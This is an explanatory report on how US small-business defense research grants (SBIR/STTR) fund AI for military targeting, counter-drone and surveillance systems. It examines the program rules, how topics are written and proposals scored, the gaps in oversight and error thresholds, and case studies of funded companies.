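# How small business defense research grants bring AI into military systems

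## The grant programs and the ordinary route to a new weapon

Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) is a United States government program that reserves a fixed share of federal research money for small companies. A related program, Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR), does the same for small companies that work with a university or other research institution. Since 1982 the two have put more than $81 billion into over 34,000 businesses, according to the University of Washington's *Trump signs SBIR/STTR reauthorization bill into law* (2026). Eleven federal agencies take part, and the Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War, spends the most. Some of the companies it pays write artificial intelligence software for weapons, drones and surveillance systems, which the armed forces may later buy.

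### Why Congress set the money aside

*SBIR and STTR Reauthorization and the Future of Small Business Innovation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the idea for these grants to the 1970s, when technological competition from abroad and a stagnant economy at home left officials worried that American industry was bad at turning research into products. Small businesses seemed like a remedy because they would take risks that large firms avoided and had more reason than universities to sell what they invented. But they got far less federal money than large firms did. Congress created SBIR in 1982 to narrow that gap, and added STTR in 1992 to move discoveries out of universities and federal laboratories.

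The 1982 law had four goals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026): to stimulate innovation, to use small businesses for the government's own research needs, to bring socially and economically disadvantaged people into the work, and to get more federally funded research onto the market. None of these goals concerns weapons, and the same statute governs awards at the Department of Education and the Pentagon. The law fits the Pentagon a little awkwardly, because many defense technologies have only one customer, so "commercialization" often means a sale to the same department that paid for the research.

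Agencies fund the programs from their existing budgets. The amount they must spend depends on their budget for extramural research, which *Small Business Research Programs* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) defines as research that companies, universities and other bodies outside the federal government perform with federal funds. An agency with an extramural budget of more than $100 million must spend at least 3.2% of it on SBIR, and one with more than $1 billion must spend a further 0.45% on STTR. Congress raised the SBIR share in steps from 2.6% in fiscal 2012 to 3.2% in fiscal 2017 and has not changed it since.

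Because the Pentagon's comptroller moves the money out of other research accounts, the two programs have no line in the annual budget request and Congress never appropriates a specific sum for them. The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026), a study that Congress required, argues that lawmakers get significantly less information about these programs than about the rest of the Pentagon's research.

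The sums are large for a small company but a tiny part of the Pentagon's budget. In fiscal 2023 the department allocated nearly $2.9 billion to the two programs, about 2% of its $145 billion for research, development, test and evaluation and about 0.3% of its total spending, though about 11% of its budget for early-stage science and technology. The government's award database lists less for that year, about $2.2 billion across 3,140 awards. The Air Force and Space Force together accounted for 54% of that lower total, more than four times the Army's share.

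### Three phases, and what each one pays

Phase I pays a company to find out whether an idea can work. The National Academies committee reports that these awards average about $150,000 across the Pentagon and that roughly one application in five succeeds. Phase II pays for a prototype, typically with $1 million over two years. A company that has already shown feasibility without SBIR or STTR money can sometimes skip Phase I through a Direct to Phase II award. Phase III covers any later work that derives from, extends or completes the earlier phases, including a purchase. It has no time limit, but the two programs don't fund it, so a military office, another agency or a private investor has to pay. The Pentagon can give the company a Phase III contract without a new competition.

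The Small Business Administration, which coordinates the programs across the government, limits the size of awards, and an agency needs a waiver to exceed the limits. As of October 2024, they were $314,363 for Phase I and $2,095,748 for Phase II, according to the Small Business Administration's *About SBIR and STTR*. They have since risen to $323,090 and $2,153,927, according to OpenGrants' *What are SBIR and STTR grants?*, a commercial guide for applicants. These figures agree with the rounded amounts that the Air Force now advertises.

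Phase II is no longer the highest level of award. The Air Force and Space Force can enlarge a Phase II award through two programs, the Tactical and Strategic Funding Increases (TACFI and STRATFI), and in 2026 Congress added a third, much larger one, the Strategic Breakthrough Award. The table shows the full sequence as given in *Get Funded*, a guide from AFWERX, the Air Force office that runs the programs.

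| Step | What it is for | Program money | Matching money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Feasibility study | Up to $323,000 | None | Up to 6 months |
| Phase II | Prototype | Up to $2.1 million | None | Up to 24 months |
| TACFI | Tactical projects with short timelines | $375,000 to $2 million | Equal amount | Up to 24 months |
| STRATFI | Moving a prototype toward operational use | $3 million to $15 million | $6 million to $45 million, government or private | Up to 48 months |
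| Strategic Breakthrough | Moving a proven technology into operational use | Up to $30 million | Equal amount, at least 20% of it from other Pentagon programs | Up to 48 months |
| Phase III | Further development or purchase | None | Not applicable | No limit |

The last of the enlargements is about fourteen times the size of an ordinary Phase II award, so "small business research" can be a misleading label at that end. The number of such awards the Pentagon can make depends on a percentage that is easy to misread. The Congressional Research Service's 2026 summary puts the limit at 0.5% of an agency's SBIR funds, but U.S. Congress' *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act* (2026) allows up to 0.5% of the whole outside research budget, taken from the SBIR share. On the Pentagon's fiscal 2023 figures, the Act's limit is roughly $400 million a year, enough for about thirteen awards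 at the maximum size, while the summary's limit would not cover even one.

The National Academies committee found that the military services make these awards through cost-based or fixed-price contracts, although people commonly call them grants. In fiscal 2021, 79% of the Air Force's awards were "cost-plus-fixed-fee" contracts, in which the government reimburses the company's costs and adds a set fee. These contracts require cost data and audits, and the committee could not see why such small awards needed them so often.

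Even a tiny AI project faces some scrutiny from its first day, but much of it concerns the company's accounts. The Department of War's guide for applicants states that acceptance of a company's final report should depend on whether the company completed the agreed work, not on the results. This rule is sensible for research, where an honest negative finding is worth paying for, but it also means that a successfully completed contract is weak evidence that the software works.

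### The lapse of 2025 and the renewal

Both programs last only as long as Congress keeps extending them. Their authority expired on 30 September 2025, after a Senate dispute. Edward Markey wanted a one-year extension first and reforms later, while Joni Ernst wanted the reforms immediately. Companies with existing contracts kept working, but agencies stopped publishing calls for proposals and made no new awards for six months.

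The Senate passed a compromise on 3 March 2026 and the House on 17 March. President Trump signed it on 13 April as Public Law 119-83, which extends both programs to 30 September 2031. The law also creates the Strategic Breakthrough Award, limits how many proposals one company can submit starting in fiscal 2027, and widens the grounds on which an agency must reject a company as a security risk. Those security checks concern foreign owners, investors and business ties. For an ordinary Phase I or Phase II award, the law adds no check on how well the technology performs.

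The Pentagon restarted the programs as soon as they were reauthorized. On the day of the signing, its small business office announced 91 new topics in a press release, Department of War's *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization* (2026), and tied the programs to six "critical technology areas", listing applied artificial intelligence first.

### How a large weapon normally gets approved

A large weapon traditionally begins with a requirement. One of the military services states what its forces need to do but cannot, and how well a new system would have to do it, such as how far a missile must fly or how many incoming drones a battery must stop. Senior officers review the requirement before the service spends much money. The service then budgets for the project by writing it into its program objective memorandum, a spending plan for the next several years. If the Pentagon's leadership and the White House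 agree, the project goes into the president's budget request and Congress votes on it. A project with its own line in the budget plan is called a program of record. Companies want that status because the funding tends to recur, and it gives members of Congress a named item they can question, cut or cancel.

Development comes next, and the Pentagon's research accounts are organized by its stages. The first three categories cover basic research, applied research and advanced technology development, and later ones pay for demonstrating and piloting systems that are closer to purchase. Engineers first test a system against its specifications. Typical users then try it under realistic conditions in an operational test. At set points, a senior official decides whether the program may continue, and production usually starts with a small batch before the full order. If the expected cost passes a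 threshold in law, the program also becomes a major defense acquisition program, with extra review, reporting and testing.

Officials rate a technology's maturity by its technology readiness level, on a scale from 1 to 9. At level 1, somebody has observed a basic principle. At level 6, a prototype has worked in conditions that resemble the real ones, and at level 9 the system has worked in actual operations. SBIR and STTR money goes mostly to the lower levels. People in the field call the stretch between a working prototype and a buyer with a budget the "valley of death" because many companies run out of money there.

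The scale is useful, but it measures maturity rather than accuracy. A program that identifies vehicles in drone video may rate fairly high because it has flown on a real aircraft, yet still mistake farm machinery for armored vehicles in a landscape its developers never filmed.

The grant programs overlap with the ordinary route to a new weapon in places. For example, before a company can get a Strategic Breakthrough Award from the Pentagon, a senior acquisition official must commit to putting its technology into a program objective memorandum. Phase I and Phase II awards do not have this condition.

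### The kinds of AI at issue

Much of the research these programs fund is unrelated to weapons. *Active announcement topics*, a list from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, includes calls for medicines that work in both soldiers and military dogs and for a method of regrowing lost fingers. The AI relevant to this report does one of five jobs.

The first is aided target recognition, in which software finds and classifies objects in images or other sensor data for a human operator or a weapon. Software for tracking and intercepting also follows a moving object, such as an incoming drone, predicts its path and guides something into it. According to Clouse, in *AFWERX, SpaceWERX open new SBIR/STTR solicitations following reauthorization*, the Air Force's priorities for its awards since the renewal include defense against drones, weapons technology, and drones that fly in combat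 with crewed aircraft.

Sensor fusion combines radar, video, radio signals and other sources into one picture. In a call that closes in January 2027, DARPA asks for AI that directs intelligence collection across several kinds of sensor and then recommends what to do. Other software steers vehicles. DARPA has asked for underwater craft that navigate and cooperate on their own. The National Academies committee mentions Compound Eye, a startup with awards from the Air Force and the Army, whose sensing technology suits any type of autonomous vehicle.

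The fifth job is analyzing surveillance data. In one 2026 call, DARPA wanted small surveillance platforms to send back less data without losing anything relevant to the mission. With such a system, an analyst on the ground sees only what the onboard software selects.

None of these functions alone makes a weapon autonomous. US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. But a munition that combines recognition, tracking and steering has most of the parts such a system needs.

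No total for AI across all the services is available, but the Army's figures indicate the scale. Its program awards more than $350 million a year, and in fiscal 2024 it had nearly $102 million in active AI projects at about 75 companies, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leverages Army SBIR and xTech prize competitions to secure AI pipeline*. About $30 million of that was for what the Army calls automated detection and prevention.

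There are reasons to suspect that a system that starts with awards like these gets less scrutiny on its way to the forces than one that starts as a large program. A small project can begin without an approved requirement or a budget line, and its software can end up inside a bigger system through a subcontract that government databases barely record. The National Academies committee counts it as an advantage that the programs are "not subject to some of the strictures faced by other defense programs".

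A $150,000 feasibility study hardly needs the reviews designed for a fighter jet, and a system that later grows into a program of record may go through those reviews anyway. Whether the grant route leaves a gap in oversight depends on when the reviews begin, and on whether AI that recognizes targets or guides an interceptor can be in use before then.

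## How the military asks for AI and chooses companies

To apply for an SBIR award from the Pentagon, a company has to answer a topic, a text of a few paragraphs to several pages in which a military office describes what it wants from small companies. For AI, the topic's wording usually determines what the software must do, how the company must show that it works, and whether anyone has to measure how often it goes wrong.

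### From a need to a topic

Fifteen services and agencies within the Pentagon offer these awards, and each has its own way of writing topics, according to *DOD's SBIR/STTR Processes* (2026), a chapter of the National Academies' review. In most, a specialist called the technical point of contact leads the work. Uniformed and civilian employees submit ideas, and the offices discuss which to pursue. The Defense Logistics Agency starts from problems that its staff report from the field, while the Missile Defense Agency looks for gaps in what its forces can do. The Missile Defense Agency and the Air Force also invite suggestions from prime contractors, the large companies that build major weapons. At DARPA, colleagues discuss a draft and the deputy director approves it. The process takes about two months in a small agency and three or four in a large one.

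Sometimes the need behind a topic is easy to trace. In September 2025 the three-star general in charge of Air Force Special Operations Command issued a memo on technology priorities. In June 2026 the Air Force published a topic on AI that searches for and tracks targets from special operations aircraft, and the memo is its only reference. The six-month lapse in the programs probably explains much of the delay between the two. HigherGov, a commercial database that reprints official topics, carries the text as *Platform-Agnostic, Open Architecture, Advanced Automated Search & Track and Target Recognition Enhancement*.

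Senior officers review the requirement for a large weapon, but the procedures that the National Academies committee describes include no equivalent review. The first description of a future targeting tool can therefore come from one specialist and a few colleagues.

The Pentagon publishes topics every month on a central website. Companies have about three weeks to read a new topic and ask questions before applications open, then about four weeks to apply. For one topic in the Department of the Navy's *25.4 Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR)* (2025), the whole period ran from 5 February to 26 March.

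### Who scores the proposals

Reviewers judge proposals on technical merit, the qualifications of the team, and the potential for commercial or government sales. Offices adjust these criteria. The Army gives the technical approach 35% of the score, commercial potential 25%, "programmatic potential" 20% and the benefit to the Army 15%. The Air Force and the Navy add defense need as a criterion.

The number of reviewers varies more than the criteria do. The Air Force and the Army use at least three. The Navy uses at least two, one of whom wrote the topic, and the technical point of contact makes the final decision. The topic's author is generally the only reviewer at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and often at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery. DARPA has no formal panel. A program manager evaluates the proposals with advice from colleagues,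 and a deputy office director has to agree.

The same person often writes the topic, helps choose the company and then supervises the work. There's a good argument for this, since that person knows the problem best. But if they overlook something, such as how much the test images differ from the places where troops will use the software, no later step in the selection is likely to catch it.

Past performance isn't a criterion for choosing companies, which is unusual in Pentagon contracting. This helps newcomers, who have no record to show. A company whose earlier software disappointed its users can also compete on equal terms, although companies with many awards must meet minimum benchmarks before they apply again.

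The three basic criteria do not cover the consequences of a wrong identification, so reviewers will consider those consequences only if the topic's author has made them part of the technical problem.

Congress requires the Pentagon to make awards within 180 days of the deadline for proposals. Clouse reports that most Air Force awards take three to nine months, so some may miss that limit. An office that meets the 180-day limit needs nine months to a year to go from a first draft to a signed contract. The reviewers' workload contributes to the delay. Since October 2026, the Pentagon has accepted only one proposal per company on each topic. Autonomy Global's *Show Me The Quan!* links this rule to a surge of AI-generated proposals.

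### Conventional topics, open topics and Direct to Phase II

Officially, conventional and open topics differ mainly in when the military user is identified. In a conventional topic, according to the Department of Defense's *Broad Agency Announcement and Commercial Solutions Opening*, the government knows the customer or end user from the start and sets out detailed requirements and performance measures. In an open topic, companies propose solutions to needs the military has not yet identified, and somebody must find a user by Phase III.

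The Air Force began using open topics in June 2018, and they have largely replaced its conventional topics. Congress was impressed enough that a 2022 law requires every participating agency to hold at least one open competition a year. Open topics do bring in new companies, but managers in smaller agencies told the National Academies committee that they struggled to find reviewers for such varied proposals, and that many proposals matched no need of theirs and so had no obvious buyer. The committee recommends that Congress allow open topics without requiring them.

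Open topics have a particular drawback for AI because the number of acceptable mistakes depends on the use. A false alarm from software that inspects engines wastes ten minutes of a mechanic's time, while one from an air defense system could bring down an airliner. If no user appears until Phase III, nobody can set a sensible limit on mistakes while the company is building the software.

Some open topics are much narrower than the name suggests. In June 2026 the Navy offered up to $200,000 for six months of counter-drone work, plus an optional $115,000. NAVAIR's *Counter-UAS SBIR Open Topic* (2026), a set of slides from the command that buys the Navy's aircraft, lists four areas of interest and a Navy contact for each, although G2Xchange quotes a line in the call that also allows ideas outside those areas. Winners receive "other transactions", agreements exempt from most federal procurement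 regulations.

In one of the four areas, the Navy wants AI that helps operators tell small drones from birds and civilian aircraft when they have only 30 to 90 seconds to act. In another, which covers drones that disguise their signatures, it wants software that improves its own detection accuracy during a mission while "eliminating humans-in-the-loop". That phrase refers to detection, not firing, but if nobody checks the detections, whoever decides to fire has to rely on the software to identify what is out there.

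The Air Force has meanwhile partly returned to starting with a need. Clouse describes a new system of "cohorts", in which the Air Force groups companies around a gap in its capabilities and from the start involves the offices that might buy the result.

Applicants for Direct to Phase II awards submit documents in place of a feasibility study, so government engineers may see the early work only on paper. How much this matters depends on what proof the topic requires. An amendment to the Department of the Air Force's *24.1 Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) Direct to Phase II (D2P2) Proposal* rules out evidence that builds on earlier SBIR or STTR projects. The original text had only barred companies from relying on such projects alone.

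For one topic in 2024, the U.S. Army accepted proposals only from winners of xTechScalable AI 2, a prize competition. Companies can enter the Army's xTech competitions with a paper as short as one page.

### What the topics ask for

The Air Force's search-and-track topic is Direct to Phase II and names the AC-130J Ghostrider, a gunship that fires on ground targets. The software would use video from the aircraft's visible-light and infrared cameras to find, follow and classify targets for the crew. The Air Force wants it to reduce the crew's workload and "accelerate closure of the kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, but gives no figure for either goal. It also wants "LLM learning" to improve recognition in all environments, without explaining what a large language model would contribute. In Phase III the software could spread to many other aircraft, with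 a "direct path to fleet-wide integration and procurement".

HigherGov's *Intelligent Threat Aware Autonomy*, an Air Force topic from April 2026, describes a more mathematical project for drones that fight alongside crewed aircraft. The software assumes that sensors have already located the drone, its targets and the enemy's weapons. It uses their positions and movements to calculate weapon engagement zones, the areas within which a weapon can hit something. It then produces a three-dimensional route, and can assign weapons to targets and coordinate several drones.

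The company succeeds if the software outperforms simple methods such as flying around every danger zone or steering straight at the target. This is a low bar because a program can beat those methods and still be unsafe. Later uses include intercepting cruise missiles, defending against drones and destroying enemy air defenses. Phase III would include flights on full-size aircraft and the safety analysis for certification.

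In May 2025, the Air Force asked for a drone that uses video and radio signals to find particular vehicles, even under camouflage or among similar cars in a parking lot, and follow them through sharp turns and tunnels, according to HigherGov's *Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Intelligence, Surveillance, Reconnaissance and Targeting (ISR-T)*. The drone must work without GPS and with little or no contact with its base. The company has to measure tracking accuracy and power use, first in simulation, but the Air Force sets no minimum for either. Besides military aircraft, the Air Force suggests law enforcement, prison security and package delivery as later markets.

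A July 2026 STTR topic takes a newer approach to aided target recognition. Companies and their university partners would adapt foundation models, large models trained on broad data before being fitted to a task, so that unmanned systems in the air, on land and at sea can combine their sensor data and agree on what a target is. Sweetspot's *Collaborative Aided Target Recognition Using Next-Generation Foundation Models for Multi-Domain Unmanned Systems* (2026) gives the Phase II goal as a working prototype on at least three physical platforms in realistic conditions. This commercial summary includes no error limits or rules on human control, but it's only one paragraph long, so the full call may include them.

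HigherGov's *Predictive Movement for Object Oriented Tracking*, a June 2026 topic for the Navy's Maritime Targeting Cell, is more explicit about errors. The center receives satellite and other sensor data on ships, submarines and aircraft around the world. The AI would follow each object, predict its movements and rank it by priority for human analysts. The Navy will judge the system on accuracy, precision (the share of flagged objects that are correctly identified), recall (the share of real objects it finds) and its rates of false positives and false negatives, but the topic sets no threshold for any of these measures.

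A threshold matters because real targets are rare. Suppose the system watches 10,000 vessels, of which 20 are hostile. It finds 19 of the 20 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 98%, but it has flagged about 200 harmless vessels, so more than nine in ten of its alerts are false. A company could report the accuracy and omit the share of false alerts unless the Navy requires both.

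Military offices can set numerical targets. In a 2026 Navy sonar topic reprinted by HigherGov, the company must cut the probability of false alerts and raise the probability of correct classification, each by at least 10% compared with current systems.

DARPA gives the most detailed requirements. Its *Semantically-Aware ISR* (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance) is a call for onboard software that reduces the data small drones send back, because a jammed radio link can't carry all their video. An operator describes a task in ordinary language, such as looking for signs that hostile forces are gathering along a ridge. The software turns this into a "mission card", analyzes the video over many frames and transmits small packets containing image fragments, movement tracks, its confidence level and its reasons.

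DARPA wants the software to cut transmitted data by at least 90% while keeping at least 85% of the full video's usefulness to the operator. The software must react within half a second and use no more than 5 watts. DARPA's more ambitious goals are a 95% to 99% cut, 90% usefulness, and success on at least one scenario that it does not disclose to the company beforehand. Because this is a Direct to Phase II topic, DARPA also requires power and speed measurements from real hardware before the award. After the award, it ties payments to milestones, several of which include measured results.

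Software that meets these numbers could still miss something serious, because the 15% of usefulness that DARPA is willing to lose could include the one event that mattered. Operators must be able to audit why the software held something back, but during the mission they would have only the software's own explanation and no footage to check it against.

The table compares the five topics with full texts by who must find the military user, what part people play, and how the office treats errors.

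| Topic | Military user | Human role | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and track | Special operations commands, named at the start | Aircrew operate the prototype; no rule on who confirms a target | No measure |
| Threat-aware autonomy | Company identifies Air Force customers in Phase I | A "mission manager", possibly software, chooses among behaviors | No error rate; company must account for uncertainty |
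| Drone that tracks vehicles | Company and Air Force look for suitable aircraft in Phase III | Little or no contact during the mission | Tracking accuracy, no minimum |
| Maritime Targeting Cell | Named at the start | Analysts work from a ranked list | False positives and negatives, no limit |
| Semantically-Aware ISR | DARPA lists candidates; company identifies at least two suitable drones before the award | Operator sets the task and can audit choices | At least 85% of full-video usefulness |

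The official distinction between topic types is looser in practice. The threat-aware and vehicle-tracking calls describe the technology in detail, as conventional topics do, but both leave it partly to the company to find a user, in one case not until Phase III.

DARPA is the only one of these offices to rule out certain uses. Its system may not release weapons, make lethal decisions or identify named people. But its list of later applications includes "sensor-to-shooter support", which means passing information from a sensor to whoever fires. The software could therefore still influence a decision to shoot through the information it selects to send.

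Another 2026 topic shows that requiring human approval is simple. HigherGov's *STRIKE AI* (2026), on plans for defending critical infrastructure, requires that commanders be able to review, change and approve each plan before anyone carries it out. It calls this "human-on-the-loop", a term that usually means a weaker arrangement in which a person watches a system and can step in.

None of the five full texts includes a legal review of the system as a weapon or as part of one. The laws they cite concern exports, foreign staff and classified information. Other rules can still apply to the projects, and a lawyer would have little to examine in a simulation. But companies plan their budgets and tests around the topic, so if a later review requires evidence about civilian vehicles, for example, the company may not have collected it.

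### How much of the money goes to AI

*Public support for research in artificial intelligence* (Chowdhury, Link and van Hasselt, 2022) was the first study to assemble project-level data on this question. It found that AI projects in the Pentagon's SBIR program received awards about 7.6% larger than average, and some evidence that smaller companies were more likely to run them. The data predate the spread of large language models, so the findings are now mostly of historical interest.

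The best recent figure is still the Army's total of nearly $102 million in active AI projects. That equals about 29% of what its program awards in a year, but AI's share of annual awards is probably lower because the total includes awards from earlier years. If a typical project lasts two years, the share would be closer to 15%.

A wider count would have to identify AI projects by their wording or by official tags, and neither method is reliable. Of the 41 topics on DARPA's current list, only four have "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or their abbreviations in the title or stated objective. Semantically-Aware ISR isn't one of them, although its full text discusses AI throughout. Award records can omit these terms too. In 2025 the Army paid $1,999,999 for Kitware's *Hi-VALUE ATR* (2025), which uses vision language models to build new target detectors from a written description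 and a few example images. Its public abstract contains neither "artificial intelligence" nor "machine learning".

Tags can miss AI work. The topic in HigherGov's *Commercial-Derived Insights for Novel Tactical Surveillance, Reconnaissance, and Tracking (TacSRT) Capabilities* (2026) has "AI-ML" among its keywords, but the Pentagon files it under "Space Technology". Word searches can also count too much, since a company that mentions AI once in a proposal about batteries counts the same as one that builds target recognition software. A single total would also combine medical triage with missile guidance.

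AI awards have just become harder to compare over time. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some still use the old term, while DARPA is updating its topics to match the order. A search for only the old terms could therefore show AI awards falling from late 2026 even if spending rises.

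## What the money has built for targeting, interception and surveillance

AI awards are hard to count, but public records are detailed enough to trace individual projects at a few companies. Contract records give the amounts and dates. Descriptions of the software come mostly from the companies' own proposal abstracts and press releases, and hardly any include a measured error rate. For each of the main cases, the table shows the furthest stage that a source other than the company confirms.

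| Project | What it does | Awards | Furthest confirmed stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpiSci | Assigns targets and chooses maneuvers in air combat | $12.4 million in 2024, after many smaller ones | Test flights, including dogfights |
| Base Operations | Sorts drone sightings near bases | Direct to Phase II in 2025 (amount undisclosed), then a TACFI of up to $2 million | Prototype |
| Danti | Answers typed questions from imagery and other data | Direct to Phase II in 2023, TACFI in 2024 | Use in a 2026 exercise |
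| Darkhive | Builds small drones and the software that links them to troops | $5 million Phase III in 2023, $49.7 million production award in 2026 | Army purchases |
| Coyote | Destroys small drones | SBIR's share is unclear | In Army service since 2019, with no AI in public descriptions of its guidance |

### Targeting and air combat

EpiSci, a company in Poway, California, writes software that flies drones and advises fighter pilots. It relied heavily on the grant programs. In *Capabilities for HAYSTAC*, a set of slides, the company's president counted more than 30 SBIR and STTR projects, eight of them in Phase II and one in Phase III (Ryu, 2022).

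The most detailed public description of EpiSci's targeting software is the company's abstract for a $1.25 million Air Force award for the F-22 fighter. Inknowvation's *AIMBOT*, an entry in a commercial database of awards, reprints the abstract. The software uses the weapons, flight performance and signatures of the aircraft (how visible they are to sensors) to analyze threats, track weapon engagement zones and divide targets among the friendly aircraft. It then plans a path and calculates the guidance for an intercept.

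The pilot sees the result as advice on a tablet or in a helmet display and decides what to do with it. EpiSci also raised the possibility of feeding the data into the aircraft's own computers. That would be a significant step, because a recommendation on the cockpit's main displays would probably look much like information from the F-22's own sensors and be harder to ignore than advice on a tablet.

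The same project includes a dogfighting coach. A trained agent picks a broad maneuver, such as how to enter a turn, and a conventional control system works out how to fly it. Because the agent never moves the controls directly, EpiSci can transfer it between aircraft more easily. After a flight, a pilot can replay any moment and see what the agent would have done.

An earlier version flew a virtual Chinese J-20 fighter, which a pilot in a real aircraft saw projected on his visor. The Batch's *Phantom Menace* describes the agent as combining deep learning, hand-written rules and reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. EpiSci could also make the agent easier to beat so that it was a useful opponent for beginners.

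Moving such an agent to the F-22 requires expensive retraining. Toyon explains in *Offline Learning and Counter Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Aircraft Combat Operations*, the abstract for a $750,000 Phase II award from the Air Force, that popular reinforcement learning algorithms cannot reuse data. This makes the finished controllers hard to adapt to a new task.

DARPA paid EpiSci $2.8 million for a related project. According to Inknowvation's *AlphaPup*, it combined expert-written rules with machine learning to play the enemy in pilot training, defend against cruise missiles and work alongside people at varying levels of risk. EpiSci promised "explicit control over maneuver, safety and weapon employment", in line with ethical and legal standards. It did not say whether a person or the software would exercise that control, which affects how US rules on autonomous weapons apply.

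These entries are better evidence of what EpiSci proposed than of what it delivered. Both list a Phase I award of one dollar, apparently a placeholder for the stage the company skipped. The AIMBOT entry also lists a Phase II end date 18 months before the start date, and does not indicate whether an F-22 pilot ever flew with the software.

EpiSci received a $12,434,000 award in December 2024 as a strategic increase to its Phase II work. The official notice, reprinted by Defense Daily, describes "modular adaptable autonomy kits for various customer missions and platforms" and does not identify any aircraft, weapon or type of target. HigherGov's contract record, *FA228025C0002*, shows a ceiling of $15 million and a latest possible end date of 13 December 2026.

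The award is labeled a sole-source acquisition in the notice but a competition with one bidder in the contract record. Both labels probably describe the same event, since the Pentagon treats the original SBIR topic as the competition.

In April 2024 EpiSci flight-tested Starling, its software for controlling groups of drones, on two types of aircraft. EpiSci (2024) reports that Starling searched an area and recognized targets automatically, and that the operators the company trained completed every task. Without the number of targets found and missed, these results show that the software runs on a drone but show little about whether anyone should trust it.

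The evidence for the dogfighting is stronger. *Applied Intuition acquires AI software firm EpiSci* (Albon, 2025) reports that the Air Force used EpiSci's software in the first dogfights between an F-16 and the X-62A, an experimental fighter jet. EpiSci and a partner also won a $6 million DARPA contract for AI that fights in teams beyond visual range. The drones will take the same tests as human pilots, according to Inside Defense's *EpiSci and PhysicsAI win first DARPA air autonomy program contract*. All of this work is experimental, and none of it puts the software in a combat squadron.

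The results of this funding are harder to trace after February 2025, when Applied Intuition, a much larger software company, bought EpiSci. A month earlier, Applied had won a Pentagon production contract worth up to $171 million. EpiSci's contract record still listed it as a small business in January 2026, probably because officials determine a company's size when they make the award.

In July 2026 Applied agreed to put its Acuity software on AeroVironment's Mayhem 10 drones. According to AeroVironment (2026), one operator would supervise teams of the drones as they "autonomously find, fix, track, target, and engage targets". It is unclear whether Acuity contains any EpiSci code. If it does, publicly funded research has moved toward a weapon through a company sale and a commercial partnership, neither of which would appear in SBIR records. Anduril similarly acquired the Fury combat drone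 by buying the small company that designed it.

Less public information is available about aided target recognition in the strict sense. One of the more informative examples is Kitware's project for the Army, which makes new detectors from only a few example pictures. Developers usually train a detector on many labeled pictures of each kind of vehicle.

This method could be very useful when an unfamiliar launcher turns up in the middle of a war and few pictures of it exist. But the shortage of pictures also makes the detector hard to check. If someone has only five photographs of the launcher and uses them all to build the detector, none are left to measure how often it misses.

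### Surveillance

Base Operations, a company in Washington, D.C., mainly sold threat information to corporate security departments before its first military award. In 2025 AFWERX gave it a Direct to Phase II contract to adapt its product for Air Mobility Command, which flies troops and cargo around the world and sends small teams to unfamiliar airfields. DefenseScoop's *Air Mobility Command enlists AI to better spot and track threats* (2025) reports that the award took less than three months and that nobody disclosed its value.

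The product uses language processing to extract information from more than 25,000 sources, and the company claims to have data on over 200 million incidents. The product uses these data to calculate a continuously updated risk score from 0 to 100 for any location. Cory Siskind, the chief executive, contrasts this with cruder ratings of high, medium or low. The finer scale makes places easier to compare but doesn't by itself make the scores more accurate. A difference between 61 and 64 could be noise, and Siskind offered no evidence of how well past scores had predicted later incidents.

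The military version has since focused on drones that fly over bases without permission. Previously, someone plotted detections from a spreadsheet on a map, sent them to an agency for two months of analysis, and got back a slide presentation that was already out of date. The new software combines detections from government sensors with open-source data. It compares flights by their paths, how often they recur and how closely they resemble one another.

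The user sees activity around the base's perimeter and a recommendation, with reasons, to examine a flight further or set it aside. A commander then decides whether to escalate. Air Mobility Command wants to know whether the person flying a drone is "careless, clueless, or criminal", according to *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge* (Vincent, 2026).

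Setting a flight aside is the riskier recommendation, because people are unlikely to look at it again. To learn which flights are harmless, the software needs past cases in which someone established who was flying and why. Such cases may be scarce, since Vincent describes the tallies of incursions as largely classified or unresolved.

Differences in sensors can also distort comparisons between bases. The head of US Northern Command reported one or two incursions a day at military installations but could not tell whether incursions were increasing or more sensors were detecting them. Base Operations wants to let a commander compare activity at a base with activity in Germany or Africa. Unless the software corrects for differences in equipment, the base with the best sensors could appear to face the greatest threat simply because it detects more.

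In June 2025 DefenseScoop reported that the command was "set to deploy" the platform. Eighteen months later it was still a prototype, although Siskind says several users told the company they could use it as it is. The Air Force's TACFI provides as much as $2 million more to turn it into an operational tool by early 2028.

Danti has got slightly further with a broader tool. A user types a question in ordinary language, and the software decides what to search for, looks through satellite imagery, signals, news and social media, and returns an answer with its sources. AFWERX (2026) reports that American special operations advisers used it in the Trojan Footprint 2026 exercise to answer unclassified questions from Georgian special forces in the field. Listing sources is a safeguard because an adviser can open the image and check it, though it helps less with anything the search missed.

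Among the surveillance companies, Darkhive has made the largest sale. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Darkhive Enters Next Phase of Drone Autonomy Development for US Air Force* reports that the company started in San Antonio in 2021 and won several Air Force SBIR awards, as well as an STTR award with the University of Alaska Fairbanks. In 2023 AFWERX gave it a $5 million Phase III contract to test autonomy software on several types of drone. The software is meant to help them navigate, avoid obstacles and fly surveillance missions with less human involvement. ExecutiveBiz reports a $95.1 million contract modification that covers small drones as well as software.

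The $49.7 million followed in 2026 from the Pentagon's Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies (APFIT) fund, which pays to move finished prototypes into production. APFIT calls it the largest single award in its history. AFWERX, which has an interest in showing that its awards produce results, presents it as building on the 2023 contract, but the details suggest a looser connection.

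Defense Daily's *DoD Awards First Round Of APFIT Projects Using FY '26 Funds* describes the purchase as an Army project on real-time command and control. The matching contract record is almost certainly HigherGov's *FA873023DB003-W15P7T26F0042* (2026), a $47.8 million order that runs until September 2027. The Army filed it under custom programming and communications security equipment, so it seems to have bought mainly a way for units to share information, with drones at most one part of it.

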